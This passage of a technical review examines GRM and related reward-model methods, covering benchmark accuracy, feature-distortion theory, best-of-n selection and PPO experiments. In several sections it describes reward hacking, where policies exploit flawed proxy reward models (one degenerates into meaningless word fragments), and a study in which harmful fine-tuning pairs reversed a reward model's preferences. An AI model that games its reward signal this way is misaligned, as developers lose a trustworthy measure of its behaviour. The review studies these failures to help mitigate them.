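For the instruction-tuned Mistral, most of the average gain comes from a 32.8-point gain after training on Alpaca Human Pref. The other four gains average 1.6 points. For the base Mistral, the whole improvement comes from two gains of about 20 points. In the other three cases, HAF was on average 2.5 points worse than the plain model.

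The very large gains appear where the plain model had learned little. After training on Alpaca Human Pref, the smallest dataset, the plain Mistral models reached only 50.4% and 56.3% accuracy on held-out pairs from it. The learning rate may be part of the reason. On both Mistral backbones, HAF used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, three times that of the plain model. Liu, Shen and colleagues also report that training with the reward loss alone is slow and that adding the DPO loss reaches the same loss value in a fraction of the time. Some of HAF's advantage on Mistral may therefore come from faster learning, which a higher learning rate might have given the plain model too.

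A different learning rate can change accuracy by this much. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained several reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter base on the same data. Two with identical settings scored 78.8% and 78.7% on the original RewardBench, while one with about seven times their learning rate scored 76.2%. The Phi-2 experiments, which used the same learning rate for both methods, avoid this problem. They suggest that HAF improves accuracy on unfamiliar data by one or two points, much less than its 4.6-point gain on familiar data.

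Liu, Shen and colleagues describe the OOD accuracy of DPO alone as close to 50%, but the differences in their table imply between 14% and 38% on RewardBench for models trained on Alpaca Human Pref or the helpful dialogue data. A model that is wrong 85% of the time has probably learned a cue, perhaps length, that favors the worse response in the new data. *RM-Bench* found no such collapse. Its DPO models outperformed standard reward models trained on the same data by 2 to 5 points on all four training sets, although they all fell below the standard models when scored without the reference model. HAF's large lead over DPO on unfamiliar data therefore may not hold in other settings.

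HAF's reward models also selected better responses. With Phi-2, HAF picked the best of four responses, as ranked by an OpenAI model, 33.8% of the time, compared with 27.4% for the plain model, 22.9% for DPO and 25% for random choice. With the instruction-tuned Mistral and eight responses, HAF picked the best one 18.2% of the time, compared with 16.0% for the plain model and 12.5% for random choice. When Liu, Shen and colleagues used the reward models in PPO, the policy trained with HAF had a growing advantage on chat prompts, but on safety prompts it was clearly ahead only in the middle of training.

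GRM's derivation relies on shared parameters to link the reward head to the LM head, and an experiment on HAF bears on that link. Liu, Shen and colleagues generated text with HAF's LM head and with a separate DPO model of similar quality, then scored both sets with HAF's reward head and an independent reward model. Relative to the DPO model's text, HAF's reward head almost always scored its own LM head's text higher than the independent model did. Training the LM head therefore influences the scores through the backbone. This influence has a drawback, because inflated scores for text from the model's own LM head could mislead a developer who uses the same network to generate responses.

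### Later benchmarks and current practice

*reWordBench* (2025) lists two GRM checkpoints, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, among the ten best scalar reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard on 2 December 2024. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that by September 2025 the 8-billion-parameter checkpoint ranked 20th, the 3-billion-parameter one 23rd and a 2-billion-parameter one 40th. The 3-billion-parameter checkpoint was still one place ahead of ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters. All three GRM checkpoints are "rewardmodel-ft" versions, so their ranks probably reflect additional training data as well as the text-generation loss.

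RewardBench 2 is harder than the original RewardBench. It uses mostly new prompts written by people, and in most categories the model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 reward models on it but published no GRM score. GRM may have scored below 72.5%, the lowest score among the 21 top models they list, or it may never have been tested.

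Their own reward models used the Bradley–Terry loss, and the results support one part of the reasoning behind GRM, that what the backbone learned before reward training clearly carries over into its scores. With the same preference data and tuned settings, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8%, and one built on the version without instruction tuning scored 64.9%. Reward models built on Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics, did especially well on the mathematics questions. These experiments don't show whether an auxiliary loss would preserve more of what the backbone learned.

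The best open reward models of mid-2025 used no auxiliary loss. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters using only the Bradley–Terry loss. They focused on the data instead, using human annotators and language models to select 26 million preference pairs. Their best 8-billion-parameter model outperformed all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks, and it leads the RewardBench 2 list with 84.1%. Even the 0.6-billion-parameter model averaged 70.9% across the seven benchmarks, close to the 71.2% of the team's previous 27-billion-parameter model.

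Liu, Zeng and colleagues are also sceptical of changes to the loss. They compared reward models built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and found that every variant with a modified loss averaged lower across benchmarks than their original model. None of these variants was GRM, and the researchers caution that the finding may not extend beyond this series. They also found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to above 90% did not reliably improve results on newer benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter GRM's rise from 84.7% to 87.0% falls within that range, which makes its independent gain on *RM-Bench* more valuable, though that gain is small.

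GRM's advantage over the plain model shrank as data increased. Between 40,000 and 400,000 pairs, its lead fell from 3.9 to 2.2 points on MT-Bench and, for the linear version of Mistral, from 10.1 to 3.2 points on RewardBench. The Skywork dataset is 65 times as large as the larger of the two datasets in GRM's main experiments, and with millions of carefully selected pairs, the remaining benefit could be negligible. The Skywork results show that a reward model can lead the benchmarks without a text-generation loss, but the team's experiments varied the data and the labelling process, so they do not measure what such a loss would add at that scale.

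## Whether the auxiliary loss works by preserving pretrained features

GRM beats plain reward models on most tests of unfamiliar data, but higher accuracy doesn't show why the method works. Yang and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to preserved pretrained features. Research on image classifiers provides fairly good evidence that a randomly initialized head distorts such features. The idea that a text-generation loss prevents this distortion in reward models has been tested much less, and other explanations fit many of the same results.

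### How a random head distorts good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared two ways of adapting a pretrained network to a new task. Fine-tuning updates the backbone and a new head together, while linear probing freezes the backbone and trains only the head. Their theory uses a simple network in which the backbone is a matrix B, the head is a vector v, and the output for an input x is v · Bx. With squared error, the gradient for the backbone is

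∇_B L = −2 Σ_i (y_i − v · Bx_i) · v x_iᵀ

Every term in the gradient ends in a training input x_i, so if a direction u is perpendicular to all the training inputs, the features Bu never change. Training does change the features of familiar inputs, and the head adapts to those changes. As a result, the head no longer fits the unchanged features of inputs that point in new directions.

Two dimensions are enough to show the problem. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained backbone computes a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. This feature is already the right answer, so the ideal head simply multiplies it by v = 1. All the training inputs lie on the first axis, for example (1, 0) with target 1. Under fine-tuning with very small steps,

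dv/dt = 2(1 − v·b₁) · b₁

db₁/dt = 2(1 − v·b₁) · v

db₂/dt = 0

These equations keep b₁² − v² constant, and training stops when v·b₁ = 1. Together the two conditions determine where the model ends up:

| Starting v | Final v | Final b₁ | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |
| −2 | −1.82 | −0.55 | 1 | −1.82 |

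The correct output is 1 in both columns. Every model fits the training data perfectly, but only the one that started with the right head is correct on the second axis. In the last row, the head starts with the wrong sign, and the backbone flips its feature before the head can recover. With a frozen backbone, v would reach 1 from any starting point. Reward heads usually start with small weights, so the row with v = 0 is closest to normal practice. Its error is the smallest of the three.

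For the general linear case, Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the fine-tuned model's out-of-distribution error that holds throughout training, so stopping early does not remove the problem. They also prove that linear probing does far better than fine-tuning out of distribution as the pretrained features approach perfection. The proofs assume that the out-of-distribution inputs include directions outside the space spanned by the training data.

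Their remedy is to train the head first and then fine-tune the whole network. They prove that this leaves no out-of-distribution error when the features are perfect, but that case is almost trivial because the head already fits the data, as in the first row of the table. The gradient is therefore zero, and fine-tuning changes nothing. The evidence that the remedy works with imperfect features is experimental.

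### Evidence from image and text classifiers

Kumar and colleagues tested the three methods on six image datasets and ten shifted test sets. In one case the model learned from sketches and then classified photographs and paintings. In another it learned from satellite images of North America and was tested on Africa and Europe. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
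|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Compared with linear probing, fine-tuning gained 2 points of accuracy on in-distribution images and lost 7 on out-of-distribution ones. Training the head before fine-tuning the whole model avoided this trade-off. Early stopping helped little. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the out-of-distribution test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy, against 67.1% for linear probing.

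They also found that, on a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The larger shift for familiar images fits the theory, but the linear model implies no movement at all along new directions, and in the real network the unfamiliar features moved almost as far. Training the head first had a much clearer effect, cutting both distances to about 0.001.

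The theory predicts an advantage for freezing only when the pretrained features already suit the task and the new data differ a lot from the training data. The advantage disappeared when either condition failed. With a weaker pretrained backbone, fine-tuning beat linear probing on unfamiliar animals by 71% to 66%. Fine-tuning also won by 92.3% to 82.7% on a test set collected in almost the same way as the training data.

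*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) extended this work to RoBERTa, a language model, using 13 text-classification datasets. Training the head first again improved accuracy and reduced feature change, partly because the head's weights grow during the first stage, an effect Kumar and colleagues had not considered. On one dataset, their norm grew from 0.8 to 31. With larger head weights, a small change in the hidden state produces a large change in the output, so the backbone doesn't have to change as much.

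Their results also bear on GRM's main experiments, which used LoRA, because they suggest that LoRA's small corrections don't prevent distortion by themselves. In a simplified linear setting, Tomihari and Sato prove that LoRA changes the features in approximately the same way as full fine-tuning, scaled by a constant that depends on LoRA's settings. In their experiments, training the head first reduced feature movement under LoRA too, from 10.6 to 4.6 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

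Head-first training would be easy to try on a reward model, and it would add little compute because the first stage trains so few weights. No published work seems to compare it with GRM or with ordinary Bradley–Terry training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes something close to the reverse. It updates an existing reward model while a policy trains against it, and at that stage freezes the backbone and changes only the head. It does this partly to save compute and partly because of evidence from other networks that retraining the last layer makes them more robust.

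GRM's remedy more closely resembles a method called FLYP. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes FLYP's main finding, that fine-tuning with the same objective as pretraining better preserves the learned features. But FLYP uses the pretraining objective to learn the new task, whereas GRM learns the task with a different objective and adds the pretraining objective to it.

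### Frozen and trained backbones with preference data

To look for distortion in reward models, Yang and colleagues compared a plain reward model with one whose backbone stayed frozen while a small nonlinear head trained on top. They used gemma-2b-it and only 8,000 preference pairs, because they expected the damage to be easiest to see with little data. The results are accuracies in percent:

| Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
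|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| Plain reward model | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |

The conclusion that training the backbone made out-of-distribution results worse holds only on HHH-Alignment. The model with the frozen backbone leads there by 3.7 points, or about eight comparisons, which is little more than one standard error. The two models are level on MT-Bench.

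With more data, the frozen model did worse than the plain model on every test. At 40,000 pairs it trailed by 1.7 points on HHH-Alignment and 0.9 on MT-Bench, and at 400,000 pairs by 7.0 and 1.7. Yang and colleagues explain that a large dataset offsets the distortion because the plain model has more trainable parameters to fit the data. In the image results, by contrast, freezing did better on datasets of 20,000 to more than a million examples. Based on Kumar and colleagues' conditions, the likely reason for the difference is that the pretrained features do not suit preference judgements well enough, or that the test sets are too similar to the training data.

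The frozen model's in-distribution scores favour the first of these. They were 62.2%, 63.9% and 63.8% with 8,000, 40,000 and 400,000 pairs, so a fifty-fold increase in data barely helped. The head had apparently extracted nearly everything it could from those hidden states.

The choice of layer may be part of the problem. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained linear reward heads on frozen models that take both images and text. The best layer was always 4 to 12 layers below the top, and for a 4-billion-parameter model it beat the last layer by 5.8 points. Because the last layer has to support next-token prediction, some features useful for judging responses may be easier to read from earlier layers. If the same is true of language-only models, testing a frozen reward model only at its last layer would underestimate what the model learned in pretraining.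 Keeping the last layer fit for text generation would also indirectly protect the features a reward head needs.

Whether freezing the backbone is enough also depends on the training pairs. Li and colleagues trained some heads on web captions paired with altered copies, such as one that changed a red fence to blue. A frozen backbone did as well as a fully trained one on these pairs. On 15,000 curated preference pairs, unfreezing the backbone raised accuracy by 11 points, to 61.3%. Detecting a wrong colour probably requires only what the model already represents, while the curated preferences seem to require new features.

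These results support a modest version of the distortion argument. Reward models need to change their backbones, at least for ordinary preference data, and GRM gets better results from that change than plain training does. The experiments with frozen backbones do not establish that GRM achieves this by preventing distortion. At 8,000 pairs, GRM's 2.9-point gain over the plain model on in-distribution data is more statistically certain than either of its out-of-distribution gains. The distortion argument can explain this, because a small training set leaves many directions uncovered even within its own distribution, but ordinary protection against overfitting would produce the same gain.

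### Other explanations for the gain

The most useful experiment for separating the explanations replaces the text used in the generation loss. Yang and colleagues trained GRM on passages from RedPajama, an open pretraining collection of web pages, scientific papers and books, instead of on the chosen responses. They used as many samples as there were preference pairs. The table gives the gain over a plain reward model, in percentage points:

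| Preference pairs | Text in the generation loss | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Chosen responses | 1.1 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| 400,000 | Pretraining text | 0.9 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| 40,000 | Chosen responses | 2.7 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| 40,000 | Pretraining text | 2.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Pretraining text, which carries no information about preferences, produced nearly the whole gain from the SFT loss at 400,000 pairs and at least half of it on every test at 40,000. This is evidence against a rival explanation, in which the SFT loss helps by supplying extra supervision through token targets that all come from answers people preferred. If that were the explanation, the gain should have disappeared with pretraining text.

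The DPO version of GRM supports the same conclusion. It uses the preference labels directly, but with 40,000 pairs it gained only 1.3 points on HHH-Alignment. This evidence is weaker because the DPO loss contributes very little gradient at the weight Yang and colleagues gave it. Positive regularization, which also rewards chosen responses but involves no text prediction, did not reproduce GRM's gains either.

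Another possibility is that predicting the chosen responses adapts the backbone to the style of chat data. Yang and colleagues list this as an advantage of their default, and it would explain why chosen responses beat pretraining text by 4.2 points on HHH-Alignment with 40,000 pairs. But adaptation to the training data should help most on data from the same source, where the difference was only 0.7 points. On MT-Bench it was 0.1 points. The HHH-Alignment difference amounts to about nine comparisons, so much of it may be due to chance. Adapting to a style can also hurt a reward model, as when Cheng and colleagues' model lost accuracy on unfamiliar data after heavy training on the replies from one dialogue collection.

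The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the added loss only slows reward learning. The factor 1 − α reduces the reward loss by just 1%, but AdamW can slow learning more. It divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. The text-generation loss adds to that estimate, so the reward gradient changes the parameters less than it would alone. The effect should grow late in training, when most pairs have wide margins and the reward gradient is small. If so, GRM would resemble a plain reward model trained with a lower learning rate or stopped sooner.

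Under both this explanation and feature preservation, pretraining text should work about as well as chosen responses, so the RedPajama experiment cannot distinguish them. A sweep of learning rates for the plain model could, but Yang and colleagues used the same rate and two passes over the data for all the reward models in their main experiments. Another informative control would be an auxiliary loss unrelated to language with gradients of similar size. In Kumar and colleagues' image experiments, the best stopping point and learning rate recovered only 2 points of out-of-distribution accuracy. If reward models behave the same way, slower learning would explain only a small part of GRM's advantage.

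### Missing measurements of feature drift

If the auxiliary loss works by preserving pretrained features, GRM's backbone should still predict text well and represent unfamiliar responses much as the original model did. Other explanations do not require this. Yang and colleagues report neither the LM head's loss on held-out text nor the distance between hidden states before and after training. An evaluator could compare GRM with a plain reward model using little compute, by attaching the original LM head to each backbone and measuring how much worse it predicts ordinary text than the original model does.

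Multiplying every hidden state by an invertible matrix, and the LM head by its inverse, leaves all token probabilities unchanged, so a trained LM head can predict text well even from hidden states that have moved far from their pretrained values. A large distance between the hidden states also does not necessarily mean that information has been lost, because a new reward head could undo the same transformation. A better test would be to train new linear heads on both backbones for a task that neither had seen, such as detecting factual errors, and compare their accuracy.

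*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) measures hidden states in a reward model, though one trained without a text-generation loss. Fine-tuning a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain reversed its preferences in seven other domains. The reversal came from two separate changes in the hidden states at the token from which the model computes its score. First, narrow preference training brought the representations of sound and harmful responses closer together, regardless of the pairs' content. Then, only when the pairs were harmful, training moved the representations of harmful responses to the side that the reward head scores positively.

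The loss of separation is good evidence that preference training can damage useful features even when the data are harmless. But the experiment started from a finished reward model and used a small, narrow dataset, so the effect may be weaker when a language model trains on hundreds of thousands of varied pairs. Repeating the experiment with GRM's added text-prediction loss would show whether that loss keeps the two kinds of response separate.

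### What accurate text prediction guarantees

Even if GRM preserves text prediction, that helps a reward model only if the features used to predict text are also useful for judging responses. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) analyzes part of this connection, treating the hidden state as a compact description of which tokens could come next. It shows that accurate prediction places tokens that occur in similar contexts close together, although the guarantee is weak for rare tokens.

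Wang divides the excess error of a linear classifier on the hidden states into two parts. Estimation error comes from having a limited number of labelled examples and shrinks as more are added. Representation error comes from the hidden states themselves, so more labels cannot remove it. Yang and colleagues' frozen model fits this account well, since its accuracy stopped improving while the number of pairs grew tenfold. Its remaining errors are probably mostly representation error, which only a change to the backbone can reduce.

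Wang's guarantee requires the evidence for each class to be close to a linear function of the hidden state, and accurate text prediction does not ensure this for human preferences. A hidden state can predict the next word very precisely without making the correctness of an argument easy to read from it. The theory also assumes essentially unlimited pretraining text, and it concerns hidden states that predict a token, whereas GRM's reward head reads the final position, where the text-generation loss has no target.

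### Ranking responses without being able to write them

Razin and colleagues provide more direct evidence that generating text and judging it are different abilities. The evidence comes from their work on implicit reward models, which score responses as DPO does.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can learn to recognize good responses without learning to write them, which contradicts a common explanation for why implicit models generalize less well. The model can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If that probability starts at one in a trillion, it can stay negligible.

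They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter implicit model distinguished valid from invalid routes in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a model with a reward head. The implicit model did not generate any valid routes, so a model can score accurately without generating well, at least on a narrow task with a clear rule.

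Razin and colleagues trace the weakness of implicit models to individual tokens instead. A reward head generalizes through the similarity between hidden states. In an implicit model, a training step multiplies that similarity by a coefficient for each pair of tokens, u from the unseen response and v from the chosen one:

ρ = 1[u = v] − π(u | context of v) − π(v | context of u) + Σ_t π(t | context of u) · π(t | context of v)

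The term 1[u = v] equals 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. Suppose "yes" and "sure" each have a 0.4 probability of beginning an answer, and the remaining probability is spread thinly over other words. If the chosen response begins with "yes", the coefficient is about 0.52 for an unseen response that also begins with "yes" and about −0.48 for one that begins with "sure". This part of the update pushes the two answers' scores in opposite directions even though they mean the same thing.

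In the simplest case, the hidden states are fixed and each response is one token. Training then changes only the LM head rows for the chosen and rejected tokens. Any two tokens absent from training keep the relative score they had before, so the model ranks them no better than chance. A reward head can still rank them correctly if the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones.

Larger experiments with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, in which the backbones also trained, gave a more mixed picture. These are average accuracies in percent:

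| Training data | Test data | Reward head | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The reward head did much better when the wording changed, but token probabilities scored 10 points higher when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not establish why. They did rule out two other explanations for the implicit models' weakness in the chat setting. Training a reward head on the hidden states of all the response's tokens did not reproduce the weakness, and it persisted when the reference model was removed from the implicit score.

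The problem comes from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own words, not from the LM head itself. Razin and colleagues also tested generative reward models that use the LM head to predict "Yes" for a good response, and these behaved like models with a reward head. GRM avoids the problem by scoring with a separate head.

The result on mathematics and code may help explain where GRM gains most. RewardBench's reasoning category consists only of these two subjects, and it accounts for much of GRM's improvement on that benchmark. Training on token probabilities may teach the backbone something that transfers to new subjects, which the reward head can then use without becoming tied to particular words. The reasoning scores are too erratic to establish this. The experiment with generic pretraining text might have tested it, but its gains are reported only for Unified-Feedback, HHH-Alignment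 and MT-Bench.

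## Resistance to best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning

Developers use a reward model mainly to select responses or train a policy, which exposes its errors more than a test set does because optimization favours responses that the model scores too highly. Suppose a reward model gives a very high score to a kind of worthless answer that the policy writes once in 1,000 attempts. Only about 0.2% of test pairs would contain such an answer, so accuracy would barely change. But if a developer draws 405 answers per prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one is worthless in this way is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁵, or 33%. PPO could do more damage by teaching the policy to write that answer every time.

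Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reinforcement learning is slow if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to generate. Their lower bound on training time rises tenfold when the variance of those scores falls a thousandfold. Best-of-n selection uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it, but the same model can work poorly for PPO.

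Their experiments also show that a reward model's accuracy depends on where the responses come from. They trained five reward models, varying the share of training pairs generated by the policy. The model trained on none of the policy's responses was the most accurate of the five on the dataset's responses (76.2%) and the least accurate on the policy's (58.7%). Reward models of this kind were poor at training the policy and tended to cause overoptimization.

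### Best-of-n selection against a gold model

Yang and colleagues tested GRM using Gao and colleagues' method, in which a gold reward model replaces human judges. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on all of Unified-Feedback. They used it to label 20,000 pairs from that collection, then trained proxy reward models based on gemma-2b-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct on those pairs. The policy was gemma-2b-it throughout. They evaluated the results on 1,000 held-out prompts and normalized the scores so that every curve starts at zero.

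For best-of-n selection, they drew up to 405 responses per prompt and measured the distance from the original policy as a KL divergence, which has a simple formula. Let u be a response's rank by proxy score among everything the policy might write, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Ordinary responses are spread evenly over this scale. The best of n responses ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the selected responses gives

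KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

because the average of log u under that density is −1/n. For n = 405, this is 6.004 − 0.998, or about 5.0 nats. About 147 responses are enough for 4 nats, so the last nat takes some 258 more responses per prompt. The formula assumes that no two responses have the same score.

With the 7-billion-parameter proxies, GRM reached an average gold score of about 1.5 and the plain reward model about 0.5. The plain model's gold score stopped improving beyond about 4 nats, although its proxy score kept rising. Both of GRM's scores rose over the whole range. The margin method and the ensembles also helped, especially an ensemble that used the lowest of its three scores, but none matched GRM. GRM's advantage was smaller with the 2-billion-parameter proxies.

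If the normalization only shifts the scores, a lead of 1.0 means the response selected using GRM has a probability of about 0.73 of being preferred under the gold model.

Not all of this lead comes from resistance to overoptimization. Gao and colleagues model the gold reward under best-of-n selection as d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. If the plain model's curve peaks at about 0.5 when d = 2, its initial slope α is about 0.5. Even if the curve never bent downward, the plain model would reach only 1.1 at 5 nats. GRM reaches 1.5 there, which requires an initial slope of at least 0.67. So if the formula fits these curves, GRM must also have picked better responses when there were few to choose from, as its higher accuracy would suggest.

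The label-smoothing results give some idea of how much scores vary between runs. With the Mistral proxies, label smoothing did worse than the other methods, and its gold score fell rapidly under both best-of-n selection and PPO. Its printed formula implies that it was in effect a second run of the plain model. If so, the gap between the two is mostly due to variation between runs.

### PPO, flipped labels and GPT-4o's verdict

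Yang and colleagues then used the same proxies to train the policy with PPO for one pass over the 20,000 training examples. GRM's gold score rose along with its proxy score. For the other methods, gold scores began to fall early in training while proxy scores rose.

Sample responses show how the policies exploited the weaker proxies. One user asked how to launch a simple diamond-shaped kite. The policy trained on the plain reward model summarized the conversation and advised the user to research wind conditions. The policy trained on the lowest-score ensemble soon began repeating meaningless word fragments. These examples are selected, but the second shows that taking the lowest score, a cautious way to combine scores, did not prevent exploitation.

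In another experiment, Yang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 25% of the training pairs, since earlier work estimates that 20% to 30% of human preference labels are wrong. Random swaps at this rate turn a certain preference into a 75% one, for which the ideal Bradley–Terry margin is log 3, or about 1.1. The better response still wins more often, so a reward model with unlimited data could learn the right order, and the harm comes mainly from fitting individual wrong labels. A regularizer should help here, and GRM's gold score peaked above 1.0 without a significant decline, while most of the other methods overoptimized more severely than with clean labels. People's mistakes are probably less random and cluster on difficult pairs or follow a shared bias, and GRM may not resist such errors as well.

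For a check that does not depend on the gold model, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare policies trained with GRM and with the plain reward model on 100 prompts, with the order of the responses randomized:

| Base of both reward models | GRM's policy wins | Ties | GRM's policy loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it | 68% | 5% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 73% | 6% | 21% |

Each win rate has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain either result. But the opposing policy's gold score had already fallen during training, so beating it does not show that GRM improved on the original gemma-2b-it. Yang and colleagues report no comparison with that model.

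### How the set-up could affect the comparison

The PPO experiments used a KL coefficient of zero, so nothing in the reward discouraged the policy from moving far from where it started. This makes differences between proxies easier to see but probably exaggerates how much they matter in practice, because developers normally add a KL penalty, which would protect a weak reward model more than a strong one. In Xu and colleagues' summarization experiments, such a penalty helped an ordinary reward model about as much as adversarial training did. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), reinforcement learning without any such restraint usually improved only modestly on the starting policy.

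The penalty's benefit depends on its size. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policy against an ordinary reward model. With a coefficient of 0.005, the trained policy won fewer than 1% of comparisons with its starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public set of instructions. Raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but improved the win rate on held-out prompts. GRM would therefore probably keep its advantage under a very weak penalty, but might lose much of it under a stronger one.

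The gold model poses a subtler problem because it has the same Mistral base as the larger proxies, and its training data include the collection their pairs came from. If the gold model and a proxy both overvalue long answers, a policy can exploit that error without losing any gold reward, and every method will look safer on the curves than it is. This need not favour GRM over the plain 7-billion-parameter proxy, which has the same base. But if GRM stays closer to the original Mistral features, its remaining errors may resemble the gold model's more than the plain proxy's errors do.

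The larger advantage with Mistral proxies fits this suspicion, but those proxies are also bigger, which could explain it. GRM's gains with Gemma proxies and GPT-4o's verdicts are evidence that a shared base is not the whole explanation. The gold model may also be unreliable on the strange text that PPO can produce, since its training data would contain little of it.

The policy had only 2 billion parameters, and a larger one might exploit errors that it did not. When Fu and colleagues trained policies on an ordinary reward model, a 2-billion-parameter policy began to overoptimize after about 10,000 steps. A 9-billion-parameter policy did so after about 1,500, and its win rate later fell to zero. Size may not be the only cause, because they adjusted the learning rate for each policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy from another family did not collapse. With a stronger policy, GRM's lead could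 widen if the plain proxy fails sooner, or shrink if the policy exploits GRM's errors too.

Because training lasted only one pass, it is also unknown where GRM's gold score would peak. The score was still rising when training ended, so overoptimization comes later than with the other methods but may still occur. Finally, each proxy was trained on only 20,000 pairs. GRM's accuracy advantage was largest when training data were scarce, so its advantage under optimization may also be smaller for reward models trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs.

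### Tests by other groups

Few later studies have run tests of this kind. Liu, Shen and colleagues reported gains for HAF-RM in best-of-n selection and PPO. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against GRAM. GRAM's proxy score and the score of a separate oracle model rose together, while the oracle scores of the competing methods soon declined. Both groups were testing their own methods. GRAM also combines text prediction with label smoothing and a generative format.

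Three papers from 2025 optimize against released GRM checkpoints. None compares GRM with a plain reward model that has the same base model and training data, so they show how well GRM performs under optimization but not how much its text-generation loss contributes.

The most favourable results come from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), which replaces the gold model with correct answers to mathematics and science questions. A 3.8-billion-parameter policy, Phi-3-Mini, wrote the responses, and each reward model selected the best of 8,192. By the formula above, that is 8 nats of optimization, compared with 5 in GRM's own experiments. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the policy without selection:

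| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MMLU (college mathematics and chemistry) | MATH (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | −5.6 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | 4.1 | 7.6 | 15.4 |
| GRM | 3 billion | 12.1 | 25.4 | 41.7 |
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | 13.1 | 16.2 | 21.7 |

On MATH, GRM's gain was nearly twice that of the much larger ArmoRM. The same paper tests a more cautious selection rule meant to prevent overoptimization. On GSM8K, this rule turned OASST's 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, but it made almost no difference for GRM on any of the three tests. This suggests that GRM had little overoptimization to correct, even with 8,192 candidates. However, the paper's theory predicts that plain best-of-n selection is already close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong. GRM may also perform best on mathematics, since much of its improvement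 on RewardBench came from mathematics and code.

In a second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues optimized policies against four public reward models, with ArmoRM as the gold model and a KL coefficient of 0.05. They used RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they measured how much the proxy and gold rewards increased. Each cell below gives the gold increase, followed in brackets by that increase as a share of the proxy increase:

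| Policy | GRM, 2B | GRM, 3B | Tulu reward model, 8B | RM-Gemma, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.176 (55%) | 0.148 (54%) | 0.173 (38%) | 0.108 (23%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 0.280 (57%) | 0.278 (57%) | 0.320 (43%) | 0.274 (31%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.105 (54%) | 0.124 (53%) | 0.097 (46%) | 0.101 (30%) |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.140 (42%) | 0.167 (58%) | 0.131 (34%) | 0.094 (16%) |

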